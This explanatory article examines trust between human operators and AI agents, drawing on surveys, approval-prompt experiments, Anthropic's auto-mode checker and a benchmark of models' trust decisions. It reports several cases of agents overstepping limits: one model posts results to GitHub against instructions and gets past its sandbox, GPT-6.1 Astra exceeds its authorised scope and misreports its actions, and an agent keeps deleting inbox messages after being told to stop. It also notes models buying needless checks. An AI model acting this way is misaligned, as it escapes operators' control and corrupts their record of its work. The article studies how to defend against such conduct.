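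Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents for 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. The remaining 70% may include error and developers' individual ways of adjusting autonomy to the activity. If trust were well calibrated, the activity would probably explain more of the variation, unless agents are about equally reliable at all 11.

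The same developers intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. They most often wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

### Approving without reading

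About 48% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. Another 34% said they skimmed them, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. (People could choose more than one answer.)

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, not significantly different from 67% of the other developers. Checking only the code is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there.

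Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to explain it. Warning people about the risks may therefore do little to change how they respond to approval prompts.

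A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. A better test of care is to insert a dangerous request and see who refuses it.

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command would not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

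The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real operator. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because five in six approved the dangerous command even early on. Poor information may explain more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, finds that user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

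It can also be reasonable not to read a prompt. Suppose that reading takes 10 seconds, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading gives the operator a 50% chance of noticing. Reading is then worthwhile only if

0.001 × 0.5 × loss > 10 seconds,

so the loss must exceed 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours of work. An operator can sensibly skip prompts for edits they could undo in a minute, but not for the deletion of a customer database. Anthropic's February study found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If software could identify those reliably, an operator would have to read about eight prompts for every 1,000 actions.

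### Rules made in advance

Operators could reduce the number of prompts by making decisions before the work starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

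One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
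| Language model referred some actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules gave weaker protection mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead were permitted by an "allow" rule. People may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, although the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

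The comparison is partly uncertain because Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules, so not everyone was randomly assigned. People may also have wanted some of the actions counted as overreach. For example, at least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight when asked. The finding is still a warning for work agreements, because a term that requires the agent to ask leaves the decision open until the operator answers, and an operator can extend the agent's authority one plausible request at a time.

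### When an agent leaves the agreed scope

An agent can also break terms that the operator stated clearly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During a test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

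The model followed the challenge's instructions and posted to the public site, even though OpenAI had designed its restricted environment to block outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Both the instruction and the software barrier failed. The model also had two conflicting instructions, so a work agreement should state whose instructions take priority. Important terms should also be repeated during long tasks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them helped it stay within them for longer.

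OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews the model's work as a whole, because actions that look acceptable separately can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no rates, so it is hard to say how much safer the model became.

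In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

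The model had also become better at finishing tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain thinks it is hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks may treat a refusal as another obstacle to get past.

The UK's AI Security Institute had separately tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says the model sometimes acted outside the scope it had been explicitly given, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the action was out of scope. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

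An agent's inaccurate reports could do more lasting damage to a negotiation than a single breach, because an operator who relaxes the terms after ten successful tasks is relying on the agent's account of those tasks. The operator needs a log that the agent cannot write or edit, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agent actions.

### Agreed limits and enforced limits

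An operator can limit an agent through instructions, which work only if the agent follows them, or through permissions, which software enforces. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If the mail program had denied the agent permission to delete, the messages would have stayed in her inbox even if the agent forgot the instruction.

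However, enforced limits cover only what someone thought to specify, and they work only if the software recognises the forbidden action. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they could do. In a simulation, rules banning one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it.

Software also can't easily judge purpose. A permission to delete branches applies equally to an abandoned branch and to one a colleague needs tomorrow. The operator can express the difference in an instruction, and an agent that understands it can apply it to cases nobody listed. The two kinds of limit can therefore share the work:

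| Term for cleaning up branches | How to hold the agent to it |
| --- | --- |
| Delete only branches that nobody needs | Instruction |
| Ask if a branch might still be in use | Instruction |
| Delete nothing on the shared server | The agent's account has no right to delete there |
| Show the list before deleting | Deletion stays locked until the operator approves the list |
| Keep a record of every command | Separate software writes the log |

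If an agent broke an instruction in 2% of tasks and the software missed 17% of those breaches, about 0.3% of tasks would include an unblocked breach (0.02 × 0.17). This estimate assumes that the two failures are independent, but an agent persistent enough to ignore an instruction may also be more likely to find a gap in the software, as OpenAI's model did.

Anthropic's auto mode combines the two approaches. A second language model checks the agent's riskier actions against what the user asked for and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns the decision to the user.

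In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The company that sells auto mode reported these figures, and it says the mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

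In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of changes. Users might prevent some of these mistakes by stating more clearly what they allow, because the checker can enforce only the agreement it finds in their messages.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), a review of approval systems, said that screening actions by risk was the only approach that promised both few prompts and high security, and that no production system used it. Claude Code's auto mode seems to be such a system. In August, Anthropic announced it as the default for most of its subscribers.

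### Can a language model judge its partner?

In a two-way negotiation, the agent also uses artificial trust to decide how far to rely on the operator. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tests whether language models rely sensibly on partners who make mistakes. Each of its 324 scenarios has three decisions, such as whether to delegate work to a partner, check it, help the partner or take over. The scenarios state the costs and the rules behind the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each stage.

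Of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol was by far the best and made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The others did so in between 56.5% and 81.5%. Three kinds of mistake are relevant to negotiation:

- *Needless checks.* In 32 scenarios, the best first choice was not to test the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046.
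- *Too much caution.* After a partner succeeded, the best choice in one scenario was to keep a basic contract, and after a failure it was to switch to one that rewarded performance. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure. Their choices followed the evidence, but they bought too much protection each time.
- *Missed chances to learn.* In 15 scenarios, it paid to accept a slightly higher cost at first to find out how good a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol did this every time, Sonnet once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

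The models estimated reliability badly, but that didn't explain all their mistakes. When Chu and Huang gave them the exact probabilities in some scenarios, Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. So an agent with a good estimate of the operator may still ask at the wrong times, just as an operator with calibrated trust can still make a bad decision.

The test is simpler than real work because the rules are explicit and the partners are simulated. Each model also attempted each scenario only once. A needless check may also make a real operator more likely to miss a dangerous command, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer of them after many prompts.

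Approval from someone who doesn't read the prompts tells the agent very little. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator would not want a deletion, and that the operator approves 97% of wanted actions. If the operator also approves 86% of unwanted ones, about the rate at which the testers approved the dangerous command, the chance after approval is

(0.10 × 0.86) / (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.09.

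The operator's approval has lowered the risk of an unwanted action only from 10% to 9%. If the operator approved only 10% of unwanted actions, the risk would fall to about 1%. Before an irreversible step, the agent would do better to ask a question that the operator can't answer without looking, such as which of the listed branches colleagues still use.
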